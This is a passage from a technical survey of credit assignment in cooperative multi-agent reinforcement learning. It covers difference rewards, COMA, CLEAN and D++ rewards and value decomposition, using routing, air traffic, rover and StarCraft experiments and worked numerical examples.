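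Tumer and colleagues cite a larger gain, a threefold improvement over shortest-path routing, from another of the group's routing studies. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the network. In the group's two tiny networks described at the start, quickest-path delays were at most about 18% above the best possible, so no reward could have improved them threefold. The threefold gain is also measured against a fixed routing rule, so it includes all the benefits of learning, some of which routers might have gained with another reward.

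### Air traffic

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, applied difference rewards in a more realistic simulator, NASA's FACET, which models American airspace and has about 5,000 users in government and industry. More than 40,000 flights cross that airspace on a typical day, too many for each aircraft to be a learning agent, so they assigned agents to "fixes", points on the ground that flight plans pass over. Each agent sets how many miles apart aircraft must stay as they approach its fix. A larger gap slows the flow and relieves congestion further along, but it delays the aircraft behind.

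$G$ combines two penalties:

$$G = -\big[(1-\alpha)\,B + \alpha\, C\big]$$

$B$ measures how late aircraft are, and $C$ measures how far each sector of airspace exceeds its official capacity. $C$ grows exponentially with the number of excess aircraft, so one badly overloaded sector adds more to $C$ than several slightly overloaded ones. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much congestion matters compared with delay. The agents used the same kind of learning rule as those in the opening two-agent example, and tried a random separation in a quarter of rounds.

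Agents with individual rewards had up to 45% less congestion than agents with the global reward, and up to 67% less than a Monte Carlo method, which simulates various changes and picks the best. The 45% figure is the better measure of the reward's effect because that comparison used the same agents and learning rule. Two of the three individual rewards were estimates of the difference reward, because each FACET run takes seconds while the penalty formula takes microseconds.

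Individual rewards had a larger advantage when the agents had more to control. In Tumer and Agogino's *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, agents could also hold aircraft on the ground and reroute them. Individual rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with the global reward, and by up to 85% compared with Monte Carlo.

A related experiment separates the effect of the reward from the effect of dividing the work among agents. In *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, Agogino and Tumer simulated 300 aircraft and two points of congestion, and improved the agents with an evolutionary method that keeps and varies the best policies. Giving each agent its own policy, scored by $G$, improved on a direct evolutionary search by 40%. Scoring each agent by its difference reward added another 30%. Comparing only the final system with the direct search would have overstated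 the effect of the reward, because it would have attributed both gains to it.

### A rival method on the beach

Earlier experiments had usually compared difference rewards with the team reward and a local reward. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) compared them with a stronger alternative. Its main test was similar to the bar problem, with 100 tourists sharing a beach divided into six sections. Each section works best with six people. Tourists have five steps to settle, and can move one section left or right at each step. The highest possible $G$ is 11.04, which requires putting 70 people in one section. An even spread would give about 6.2.

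Resource abstraction puts the sections into groups. An agent in an uncrowded section receives that section's value, while one in an overcrowded section receives a negative reward that depends on attendance across the whole group. Malialis and colleagues found that with five steps per episode, every grouping they tried beat the difference reward, and the best one reached the maximum. The difference reward caught up only when episodes lasted 15 steps or more. With 1,000 agents and 20 sections, the best grouping still beat it after 20 steps.

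Resource abstraction also outperformed difference rewards in a traffic simulation with 500 cars and nine lanes of different sizes and importance. Both methods did far better than the local and team rewards, but only resource abstraction reached maximum performance. When simulated accidents halved the capacity of two lanes, performance with resource abstraction dropped and then recovered fully. With difference rewards, it barely changed but stayed below the maximum.

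Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the 100-tourist test with the same learning settings and got a different result. In their runs, the difference reward was among the best methods. In the original ones, it had levelled off at around 8. They also pointed to a mistake in the published formula, which subtracted

$$x\,e^{-(x-1)/c} \quad\text{instead of}\quad (x-1)\,e^{-(x-1)/c}$$

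where $x$ is the number of people in the agent's section and $c$ is the section's capacity. The wrong version takes away one person's crowding but still counts that person's enjoyment. This makes a large difference. A sixth person joining a section of five raises $G$ by 0.034, so the correct reward is +0.034. The wrong formula gives −0.40, while joining a crowd of 70 earns almost exactly 0. Agents following it would abandon good sections for the crowd.

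The error may have been only in the printed formula. A copy of the 2016 paper posted in 2019 has the correct one, and in the longer episodes Malialis and colleagues' difference-reward agents reached the best result, an arrangement that agents following the wrong formula would have had an incentive to leave. The cause of the disagreement over five-step episodes is therefore still unclear. Rădulescu and colleagues did not repeat the test with 1,000 agents, so they have not challenged the rival's advantage there.

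They did explain why resource abstraction works, and when it should fail. The penalty for starting to overcrowd a section grows with the size of its group. In an example with five sections, it is about 2 points for a section on its own and 11 for a group of five. Agents therefore overcrowd the smallest group. If the designer puts one section in a group by itself, the agents overcrowd only that section, which is the best solution. But the designer has to know the form of the best solution in advance, which a difference reward doesn't require.

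To test the point, Rădulescu and colleagues built a road network where choosing a route affects traffic on other routes. It has the same layout as the Braess example, with 50 cars and three routes from A to D, and each road works best with five cars. Difference rewards reached the maximum of 5.22. No grouping of routes or individual roads that they tried reached it, and one did worse than the local and team rewards. In a second version, the best solution was to overcrowd the route using the link, and both difference rewards and the grouping that encouraged this reached the maximum. Each test had 30 runs, but they used only one small network, and Rădulescu and colleagues call for tests on larger ones.

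### From simulations to robots

All of these experiments ran on computers. In most of them, the designers had written the formula for $G$ themselves, and recalculating it with an agent removed took very little computation, which is the easiest case for a difference reward. The group that invented the method ran most of the tests. The work by Malialis and by Rădulescu shows why outside tests matter, since the first identified a competing method that could outperform difference rewards and the second identified tasks where that method could not. Yliniemi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on difference rewards for years, warn that they "are not a miracle cure", because someone has to calculate each agent's contribution.

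*COSAC* (2026) tests a related idea, counterfactual credit, in a physics simulation of robotic assembly. Five agents place parts one after another, each choosing from four options, and receive a single team reward once the assembly has settled. In one task the reward is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, and in the other it depends on how the placements fit together. Some versions add random errors to the placements, as a real robot arm would. The comparison with rival methods is weakened because the experimenters tuned the learning settings for their own method and reused them for the others, which may have needed different ones.

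Two projects used physical robots but did not train them with difference rewards. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) reports tests on the Robotarium, a public laboratory where researchers can run their programs on small wheeled robots. The robots differed in speed, carrying capacity and sensor range. They were trained with QMIX, an algorithm that learns from the team reward and splits an estimate of the team's value into one estimate per agent. The hardware results are averages over five episodes.

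*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) trained robots to carry parts from machines to a drop-off area, first in simulation and then with real robots. An earlier scheme penalized every robot equally while machines were waiting. The new scheme penalizes only robots that aren't carrying a part, since a robot in the middle of a delivery can do little about a waiting machine. This removes some of the same noise as a difference reward would, but it doesn't measure each robot's contribution. If neither of two robots is carrying a part and one is already on its way to the only waiting machine, both are still penalized, although the second could not have helped.

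## What if the counterfactual cannot be computed?

A difference reward contains information that the global reward does not. When both agents in the two-router example use link X, $G$ is 13, and agent 1's difference reward is 1 because $G$ would be 12 without agent 1. The 12 cannot be calculated from the 13 alone, so computing the difference reward requires working out $G$ for a joint action that never happened.

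Much of the method's advantage comes from this extra information. Bagnell and Ng's limit on learning speed applies to algorithms that receive one value of $G$ per trial. A designer who also supplies the value $G$ would have without each agent provides $n+1$ numbers per trial. In Bagnell and Ng's one-step problem, every agent could use those numbers to determine after a single trial whether its action was right. So when an experiment compares difference rewards with the team reward, the agents that receive difference rewards also have more information.

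The designer can get the missing values from the formula for $G$, a simulator or a model of past results. Using the formula usually takes the least computation, but the designer must also know what every agent did. A simulator has to run again for each agent, and each rerun must start from the same state and repeat the same random events, or the noise from those events won't cancel. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out that many simple test problems allow such exact replays, but the video game StarCraft and the real world do not.

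### Leaving out what an agent cannot see

An agent may know the formula for $G$ but observe only part of the system, as the rovers with limited sight did. It can then leave the unseen part out of the calculation, in one of two ways:

$$G(\text{everything}) - G(\text{seen part without agent } i)$$

$$G(\text{seen part}) - G(\text{seen part without agent } i)$$

Suppose $G$ is the total output of four districts and the agent can see three of them. The first reward is factored, because the agent cannot change the subtracted term. But if the fourth district's output rises by 50 points for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent's reward also rises by 50. The second reward removes this noise, but it isn't factored, because it leaves out any harm the agent does in the fourth district.

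Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, compared the two rewards in simulations with 50 agents that could observe either 75% or 25% of the system. The second reward consistently led to a higher $G$, although its degree of factoredness fell to about 90%. Agents with either reward outperformed agents given the team reward for the whole system. A small loss of alignment can therefore be worth accepting if it removes enough noise. On a harder problem in the same paper, however, three of the four limited-view rewards led to a $G$ that fell over time.

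### Fitting a model of G

If nobody knows the formula for $G$, a designer can estimate $G$ from data. Proper and Tumer did this for simulated air traffic in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning* (2012). As in the earlier air traffic experiments, each agent set the separation between aircraft approaching a fix. They trained neural networks on 10,000 random examples to predict delay and congestion at each airport from the choices of the agents around it, then added up the predictions to estimate $G$. They calculated this estimate once with the agents' real choices and once with one agent's separation set to zero, and gave that agent the difference as its reward.

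Agents with the estimated difference reward outperformed agents with a local reward or the true $G$. The advantage was larger in a simulation with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights. Proper and Tumer also trained agents on the model's estimate of $G$ itself. Those agents did about as well as agents with the true $G$, and slightly worse in the larger simulation. This suggests that the improvement came from the subtraction and not from the model smoothing out noise. But the model relied on considerable knowledge of the task, including which agents affected which airport and separate figures for delay and congestion at each one.

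Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, tried to do without such knowledge. In their method, each agent learns its own estimate of $G$, written $\hat G_i$, from its own state and action and the value of $G$ that everyone receives. In a task with no states, its reward is

$$\hat D_i = G(a) - \hat G_i(a_i^0)$$

where $a_i^0$ is the default action. In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this reward eventually did as well as the exact difference reward and almost ten times as well as $G$, although learning took longer than with the exact version. The table shows how it did in the rover domain.

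| Rovers | Compared with exact difference reward | Compared with G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% of its performance | 23% better |
| 100 | 79% of its performance | 49% better |

These are good results for agents that know so little, but it is unclear why the method works. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the other agents did in that round, so it cannot cancel the noise they cause. Suppose agent 1 in the router example has Y as its default and agent 2 picks a link at random. The estimate $\hat G_1(Y)$ settles near 8, the average of 14 and 2. On link X, agent 1 receives 13 − 8 = 5 when agent 2 also uses X, and 5 − 8 = −3 when it doesn't. The reward still varies by 8 points, as $G$ does. With an exact difference reward and the same default, it would vary by 4.

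The subtraction may help in other ways. Because $\hat G_i$ is a running estimate, subtracting it can remove slow changes in the team's performance, much as Chang and colleagues' filter does. It also keeps rewards near zero, which can change how an agent explores. If all of an agent's estimates start at 0 and every reward is positive, the first action it tries looks better than the rest. The subtraction makes some rewards negative, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

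Colby and colleagues acknowledge that an estimated reward is no longer guaranteed to be factored. In a million random rover situations, the agents' estimates agreed with the direction of change in $G$ 94% of the time with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. They also ran policies from a simulation on five real robots, with people serving as points of interest. In one trial, the robots fully observed nine of ten people. In another, they fully observed all ten, although one robot failed to find a safe path.

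### Exploring in private

An agent's exploration adds noise to its teammates' rewards and can also change what they learn. Suppose a team of 100 agents does best when exactly 10 are switched on. Each agent explores in 10% of rounds by choosing on or off at random, so exploration switches on about five agents per round. The agents therefore learn policies in which only five or six switch on by choice. When exploration stops, the team has only those five or six instead of the 10 it needs.

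In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (2015), Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation. Agents that had trained with 10% exploration did best when about 10% of the team was still acting at random. A difference reward doesn't solve the problem, because it measures an agent's contribution given what its teammates did, including their random actions.

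HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer, in *CLEAN Rewards for Improving Multiagent Coordination in the Presence of Exploration*, proposed moving the experiments out of the environment. CLEAN stands for "Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise". Every agent always takes the action it currently thinks best. It then picks an alternative action, $a_i'$, and calculates what would have happened if it had taken that instead:

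$$C_i = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a)$$

A positive result means the alternative would have been better. The agent updates its estimate for the alternative without taking it, so the experiment doesn't affect its teammates. In the usual difference reward, the agent instead takes the action being evaluated, and the default is hypothetical.

HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, tested the method on the "Gaussian squeeze" problem. Each agent contributes a number, and the team scores

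$$G = x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $x$ is the sum of the contributions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the target and how quickly the score falls away from it. With 1,000 agents, those using CLEAN rewards performed about five times as well as those using difference rewards, the next best method. The problem suits CLEAN rewards unusually well, because every agent's contribution enters the same sum and a few random choices can move the whole team off target.

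CLEAN rewards depend on the formula for $G$ even more than difference rewards do, because agents learn only from counterfactuals. Colby and colleagues (2015) replaced the formula with a local estimate of the same kind as in their later work. The reward becomes the difference between two estimates, $\hat G_i(a_i') - \hat G_i(a_i^0)$. With 1,000 agents that each had 15 possible actions, this version reached 94% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards and clearly outperformed difference rewards. With 10 actions, it reached only 75% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards and 78% of the performance of difference rewards. Colby and colleagues explain that exploration does less damage when agents have fewer actions, so errors in the estimate matter more.

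The estimates can also be out of date. An agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and updates only that action's estimate. Its estimates for the other actions therefore come from earlier rounds, when those actions ranked highest and its teammates may have been acting differently.

The approximate difference reward sometimes beat the exact one. This may be because the exact calculation holds every other agent's action fixed. Suppose a team of 100 agents needs 10 switched on and has 9. Each of the other 91 correctly calculates that switching on would help, but if they all do it, all 100 are on. Colby and colleagues suggest that local estimates differ enough between agents to stop so many from switching at once.

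### Working out later effects without a rerun

The counterfactual is harder to compute when an agent's actions have later effects. The earlier solution was to clamp the agent's effect set, but this requires knowing what belongs in the set. Running the system again avoids this problem but requires one run per agent.

Wolpert and Lawson found a way to avoid the rerun when the system's dynamics are linear and Markovian, meaning that each state depends only on the one before it. Let $z_0$ list the starting values of the agents' actions and the environment, and let $z = Cz_0$ be the state the system later reaches. The matrix $C$ describes how the starting values spread through the system. Because the effects simply add up, the state without agent $i$'s action is

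$$z_{\text{without } i} = z - x_i\, c_i$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's starting action and $c_i$ is the column of $C$ that describes its effects.

Suppose two pumps fill two tanks over a day. Pump 1 adds 3 litres to tank A and 1 to tank B, and pump 2 adds 2 litres to A and 4 to B. When both run, each tank ends up with 5 litres. Subtracting pump 1's effects leaves 2 litres in A and 4 in B. If $G$ is the product of the two amounts, pump 1's difference reward is 25 − 8 = 17. This subtraction requires the dynamics to be linear, but $G$ can be nonlinear. The system has already run once, so the designer can compute the counterfactual state from just the final state, the agent's action and its column of $C$.

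The method needs much more computation when effects interact. For quadratic dynamics, Wolpert and Lawson treat each product of two starting values as a separate variable, then must subtract every term that contains the agent's action, about 50 terms in a system of 50 agents. For arbitrary dynamics, $n$ agents with two possible actions each have $2^n$ joint states, which is more than $10^{15}$ for 50 agents. Their alternative is a Taylor series, which uses the slopes of the dynamics at the real starting point to estimate the effect of a small change. With this approximation, agents using the difference utility chose better actions than agents using the team reward, who did no better than chance. The approximation still requires knowing the dynamics well enough to calculate the slopes.

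### COMA

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), learns the long-term results of actions from experience. It is an actor-critic method. The actor is the agent's policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of how good actions are, used to update the policy.

COMA uses one central critic, $Q(s,a)$, for the whole team. It estimates the total future reward if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies. During training, the critic has access to the full state and every agent's action. Each policy uses only what its own agent has observed, so the team can act without the critic once training ends.

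To calculate agent $i$'s learning signal, COMA subtracts the average of $Q$ over the actions the agent might have taken, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\,Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

COMA's advantage is the aristocrat utility with $Q$ in place of $G$. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing the difference with a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

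Using $Q$ also accounts for later effects. In the earlier gate example, agent 1 can open a gate, and agent 2 then carries a crate through for 5 points. An accurate critic gives 5 for opening the gate and 0 for leaving it shut. If agent 1 opens it half the time, the average is 2.5, so the signals are +2.5 and −2.5. The critic's estimate includes what agent 2 will do next, so nobody has to specify an effect set.

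#### A three-action example

Suppose a soldier in a game can attack, wait or retreat, and the table gives the critic's values with its teammates' actions fixed. The policy stores a preference for each action and turns these into probabilities using the softmax formula. After each round, the learning rule changes the preference for attacking by the signal times 0.7 if the soldier attacked, and by the signal times −0.3 if it didn't. These factors come from $\nabla\log\pi_i$ when the probability of attacking is 0.3. (The learning rate is left out because it scales every row equally.)

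| Action | Probability | Q | COMA's signal | Change using Q | Change using COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.3 | 12 | +2.2 | +8.40 | +1.54 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 10 | +0.2 | −3.00 | −0.06 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | 6 | −3.8 | −1.80 | +1.14 |
| **Weighted average** | | 9.8 | 0 | +0.66 | +0.66 |

Both signals make attacking more likely by the same amount on average, but the variance of the individual changes is about 48 times smaller with COMA's signal. With $Q$ as the signal, a retreat makes the soldier less likely to attack, because the retreat's $Q$ value of 6 is positive. With COMA's signal, a retreat counts as worse than average, so attacking becomes more likely.

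As with the aristocrat utility, a teammate's choice that adds the same amount to all three values leaves COMA's signals unchanged.

#### Why the average direction stays the same

The last row of the table illustrates the earlier result that a subtracted quantity leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged if it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. For COMA, whose agents choose independently given what they have observed, the proof is short. Let $b(s,a_{-i})$ be the baseline that COMA subtracts. Its average contribution to the change in the policy is

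$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i)\;b(s,a_{-i})$$

Since $\pi_i\nabla\log\pi_i = \nabla\pi_i$, and the baseline is the same for every action of agent $i$, this equals

$$b(s,a_{-i})\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i) = b(s,a_{-i})\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives lower variance and better credit assignment as two reasons for COMA's baseline. The proof suggests that these are the same benefit. The baseline makes the credit an action receives in each round less dependent on luck and on teammates, without changing that credit on average.

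COMA also avoids the self-consistency problem, because a policy-gradient agent uses each signal once, with the baseline for its current policy, and then discards it.

However, the proof covers only the baseline. COMA also takes the first term, $Q(s,a)$, from the critic, so a wrong critic can push the policy in the wrong direction. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, but their proof assumes further conditions, including a suitable form of critic and policies that change slowly enough for the critic to keep up.

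#### The cost of a central critic

A network with a separate output for every joint action would soon become too large, since just five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's network instead takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions, ten in this case. A single pass through the network then produces all the values needed to compute that agent's signal.

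Averaging over every action works only when the agent has a short list of actions. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, Foerster and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample. Huang's method does something similar for simulated cars.

#### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles, where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The team received points for damaging and killing enemies and for winning, and lost points for damage to its own units. The table shows the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs per method. "Separate critics" gives the better of two versions in which each agent's critic received only that agent's observations. The "ordinary baseline" averages over everyone's actions, so it doesn't remove the effect of teammates' actions.

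| Units on each side | Hand-written rule | Separate critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of the counterfactual, because both methods learn $Q$ with a central critic. COMA learned faster, and its win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence intervals for the final results overlap in three of the four scenarios, so the advantage is consistent but not large. In two of the first three scenarios, switching from separate critics to a central one made at least as much difference as the counterfactual. In the last scenario, COMA's average was well below that of a simple rule under which the units run forward and attack one enemy at a time.

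All these teams had three to five agents. Foerster and colleagues expected larger teams to be difficult because a central critic is harder to train and exploration is harder to coordinate.

### Learning the reward instead

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that COMA's critic is unnecessarily hard to train. The critic learns $Q$ by bootstrapping, which means that after each step it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward received plus its own estimate of what will follow. Errors in later estimates therefore spread to earlier ones. The correct value of $Q$ also keeps changing, because it depends on the policies, which the agents are still learning.

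The immediate reward, $R(s,a)$, doesn't depend on what the agents will do later, and every step provides an observed value to train on. Learning $R$ is therefore ordinary regression, although the number of joint actions the network must handle still grows exponentially with the size of the team.

Castellini and colleagues' algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, calculates the aristocrat utility from the immediate reward at each step and adds up the results over the rest of the episode. It uses the exact reward function if the designer knows it. Otherwise, a version called Dr.ReinforceR learns a reward network and uses

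$$r_t - \sum_{b}\pi_i(b)\,R_\psi\big(s_t,(b,a_{-i})\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the real reward at step $t$ and $R_\psi$ is the network's estimate. Unlike COMA, it needs the network only for the subtracted term.

They tested both versions, Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward function and Dr.ReinforceR with a learned one, on a 10×10 grid, with ten runs per method. In one task, rovers had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. In larger teams, both did worse, but Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA. Dr.Reinforce did well at every size, so errors in the learned reward probably explain much of the gap between the two versions.

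COMA did even worse in the predator task. With five or eight predators, it performed below agents that learned separately from the team reward, while Dr.ReinforceR stayed close to the exact version. To see why, Castellini and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with the true values. The reward network was generally more accurate, especially in the rover task. But in that task its errors grew with team size in situations the agents had rarely visited, and computing a counterfactual often requires predictions for those situations.

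The comparison may be somewhat unfair to COMA. Castellini and colleagues chose each method's learning rates using teams of three, kept them for larger teams, and didn't tune the other settings. They also used the same small network for COMA's $Q$ critic as for the reward, although they argue that $Q$ is harder to learn.

Dr.Reinforce has a more basic limitation, which the gate example shows. Agent 1 opens the gate, and at the next step agent 2 delivers the crate for a reward of 5. Dr.Reinforce compares this 5 with the average reward over agent 1's possible actions at that later step. By then the gate is open and agent 1's choice makes no difference, so the average is also 5 and agent 1 receives 0. Agent 1 also receives 0 if it leaves the gate shut, so it never learns to open the gate. COMA would have given it +2.5 for opening the gate and −2.5 for leaving it shut.

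Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their subtraction doesn't change the average direction of learning, but the proof treats later states as if the agent's earlier action could not affect them. It is valid for the term subtracted at the step where the agent acts, but not for the terms subtracted at later steps. The problem may have gone unnoticed in the two grid tasks because a good move there usually brings a reward almost immediately.

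### Credit without an explicit counterfactual

Value decomposition avoids calculating counterfactuals. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) give each agent its own value estimate and train the estimates so that their sum predicts the team's future reward. If an agent's action regularly occurs with a higher team reward, training raises that agent's estimate for that action. QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible formula whose combined value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. Each agent can then choose its own highest-valued action, and together these choices give the highest combined value.

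This restriction causes trouble when an agent's best action depends on a teammate's simultaneous choice. If both routers in the earlier example pick links at random, $G$ averages 9 when agent 1 uses X and 8 when it uses Y. VDN therefore ranks X above Y for agent 1, even though Y is better whenever agent 2 uses X. The ranking reverses only when agent 2 uses X in more than three quarters of rounds. QMIX can represent more kinds of teamwork, but it also gives agent 1 the same ranking whichever link agent 2 uses, unless agent 1 can observe something that predicts agent 2's choice. A difference reward has no such restriction because it measures agent 1's contribution given what agent 2 actually did.

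## What counts as an agent's own contribution?

If the agents' contributions to $G$ simply add up, there is only one sensible measure of what each agent added. There are several when the agents' efforts interact, and a team's difference rewards can then sum to more or less than the team achieved.

### Redundancy, necessity and additivity

Suppose two agents can each work or stay idle, and $G$ is 1 when both work. In a redundant task, either agent can do the job alone, as when two rovers photograph the same rock. In a task that needs both agents, like lifting the box that takes two to lift, neither achieves anything alone. In an additive task, each agent does half the job. The table uses "idle" as the default action.

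| Task | G if neither, one or both work | Each agent's difference reward when both work | Sum of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both necessary | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Additive | 0, ½, 1 | ½ | 1 |

The redundant task looks the most unfair, because two agents succeed at a job and neither receives a reward. Yliniemi and colleagues note that the same thing happens when two rovers observe a point of interest equally well.

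These sums don't matter here because a learning agent's rewards, unlike an employee's wages, don't come out of a budget. Learning depends on the gap between an agent's rewards for working and for staying idle, which equals the change in $G$, as with any difference utility. When both agents work on the redundant task, the gap is zero because either could stop without lowering $G$. If agent 1 stops, agent 2's difference reward for working rises to 1, so agent 2 has a reason to continue.

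Zero credit for redundant work can even be useful. Suppose each working agent uses fuel, which lowers $G$ by 0.3. In the redundant task, $G$ is then 0.7 with one agent working and 0.4 with two. When both work, each has a difference reward of −0.3, so each learns to stop, although the team needs one of them to keep working. If both stop together, $G$ falls to 0 and each would gain 0.7 by starting again, so they may switch on and off together until one happens to switch without the other. The team reward doesn't solve this problem either, because it changes by the same amount as the difference reward when one agent switches.

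If the second agent is a valuable backup, $G$ should reflect this, and the difference reward will too. Suppose there is no fuel cost, but each robot breaks down in 10% of rounds, independently of the other. $G$ then averages 0.99 with two robots and 0.90 with one, so the backup adds 0.09. Agent 1's difference reward is 1 in the 9% of rounds when it works and agent 2 breaks down, and 0 in all other rounds, so it also averages 0.09.

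When both agents are necessary, the generous rewards for success do no harm. The problem arises before they succeed, when an agent that starts working alone earns nothing and has no reason to try again.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

A task is tightly coupled if it earns nothing unless at least $k$ agents act together. Zerbel and Tumer's *The Power of Suggestion* gives the example of a heavy table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it before the others have learned to lift has chosen the right action but receives no reward. A difference reward removes the noise from other agents, but it is also zero here, because the team earns nothing with or without that agent's attempt.

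*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) studied this problem in a version of the rover domain with 12 robots and 10 points of interest. Each point required observations from three robots in one test and from six in another. Suppose each robot picks a point at random and all views are equally good. A robot's presence then changes $G$, giving it a useful signal, only if exactly two of the other 11 robots pick the same point, or exactly five when a point needs six robots. This happens in about 21% of rounds when a point needs three robots, and in about one round in 400 when it needs six. Real robots also have to reach the point at the same time, so a useful signal is even rarer.

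The method in *D++* gives an agent credit for actions that would succeed if it had more partners. Instead of removing the agent, the designer adds $n$ copies of it to the team and calculates how much $G$ would rise per copy:

$$D_{++}(i, n) = \frac{G(\text{team plus } n \text{ copies of agent } i) - G(\text{team})}{n}$$

Setting $n = -1$ removes one copy, which is the agent itself, and the formula becomes the ordinary difference reward. Zerbel and Tumer describe how to choose $n$:

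1. Calculate the ordinary difference reward.
2. Calculate $D_{++}$ with as many copies as the agent has teammates. If this is no higher than the difference reward, give the agent the difference reward.
3. Otherwise, try one copy, then two, and so on. Stop as soon as an extra copy increases $D_{++}$, and give the agent that amount.

If moving the table is worth 1 and takes exactly three agents, each agent that is lifting receives the following rewards.

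| Agents lifting | G | Difference reward | Copies needed | Reward with D++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | ½ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |

Dividing by $n$ makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing. Once three agents are lifting, extra copies add nothing, so the method must switch back to the difference reward.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues trained the robots' neural networks with an evolutionary method and found that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward. They also tested teams of nine robots of different types, with 15 points of interest that each needed a particular mix of types. Learning with the two older rewards became harder when a point needed more robots or a mix of types, but robots using D++ could still learn good policies. In the tests with mixed types, the comparison counted each method's evaluations of $G$,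 which is fair because D++ needs several for each agent.

Because D++ is not factored, its extra signal can reward an agent for lowering $G$. Suppose three agents are moving a table worth 1, and another table worth 10 also needs three agents. If one agent leaves and waits alone at the valuable table, $G$ falls from 1 to 0, but the agent's reward rises from 1 to 5. Leaving may help the team, since $G$ rises to 10 if the other two follow, and ordinary difference rewards would have given no agent a reason to leave first. But if the other two don't follow, the agent still has a reason to keep waiting.

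Zerbel and Tumer tried to steer agents away from such hopeless waits. In their task, agents watch the sides of a polygon, and a target can hide behind any unwatched side. An agent that finds a hexagon needs five partners, while one that finds a triangle needs only two. A supervisor outside the team can replace the hexagon agent's copies with "null partners" that do nothing, which reduces that agent's reward to zero. Teams that received such suggestions settled on the desired behaviour more reliably. However, the agents then learn partly from the supervisor's preferences, so a poor supervisor could steer them away from a task they could do.

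Copies cause a different problem when a task needs different kinds of agent. Five copies of a rover with a camera cannot replace a missing rover with a drill. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) let agents learn which types of hypothetical partner to use. Each agent records which types led to a reward and picks those types more often. With 18 rovers of three types and 10 points of interest, this method beat picking partner types at random by more than 40%. Agents using plain copies or the team reward failed to learn to coordinate.

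The advantage over random choice grew with the number of types, because random choice becomes less likely to find the right partners. If a point needs one rover from each of three types, two randomly chosen partners are the right pair 2 times in 9. With 15 types to choose from and two particular ones still needed, they are the right pair only 2 times in 225. The learned method still worked well with 15 types. It did worse when an agent started with a strong but wrong belief about which partners were useful, because the agent then never learned which type to pick.

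Dixit and colleagues found that plain copies fail in mixed teams, which seems to conflict with the good results for mixed teams in the 2016 work. The difference may be that the earlier experiments let agents add partners of other types, since copies of a single type could not have supplied the missing types.

Tightly coupled rover tasks are still a standard test. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses one in which the team receives $G$ only at the end of each episode, so agents must make a long sequence of coordinated moves before they learn anything. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026), whether a point counts also depends on how long the rovers stay there together.

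### Dividing G with the Shapley value

A difference reward treats each agent as if it had been the last to join the team. In the redundant task, the last agent to join adds nothing. When both agents are necessary, the last one completes the job and so adds all of $G$. The two rewards don't add up to $G$ because the method treats both agents as the last to join.

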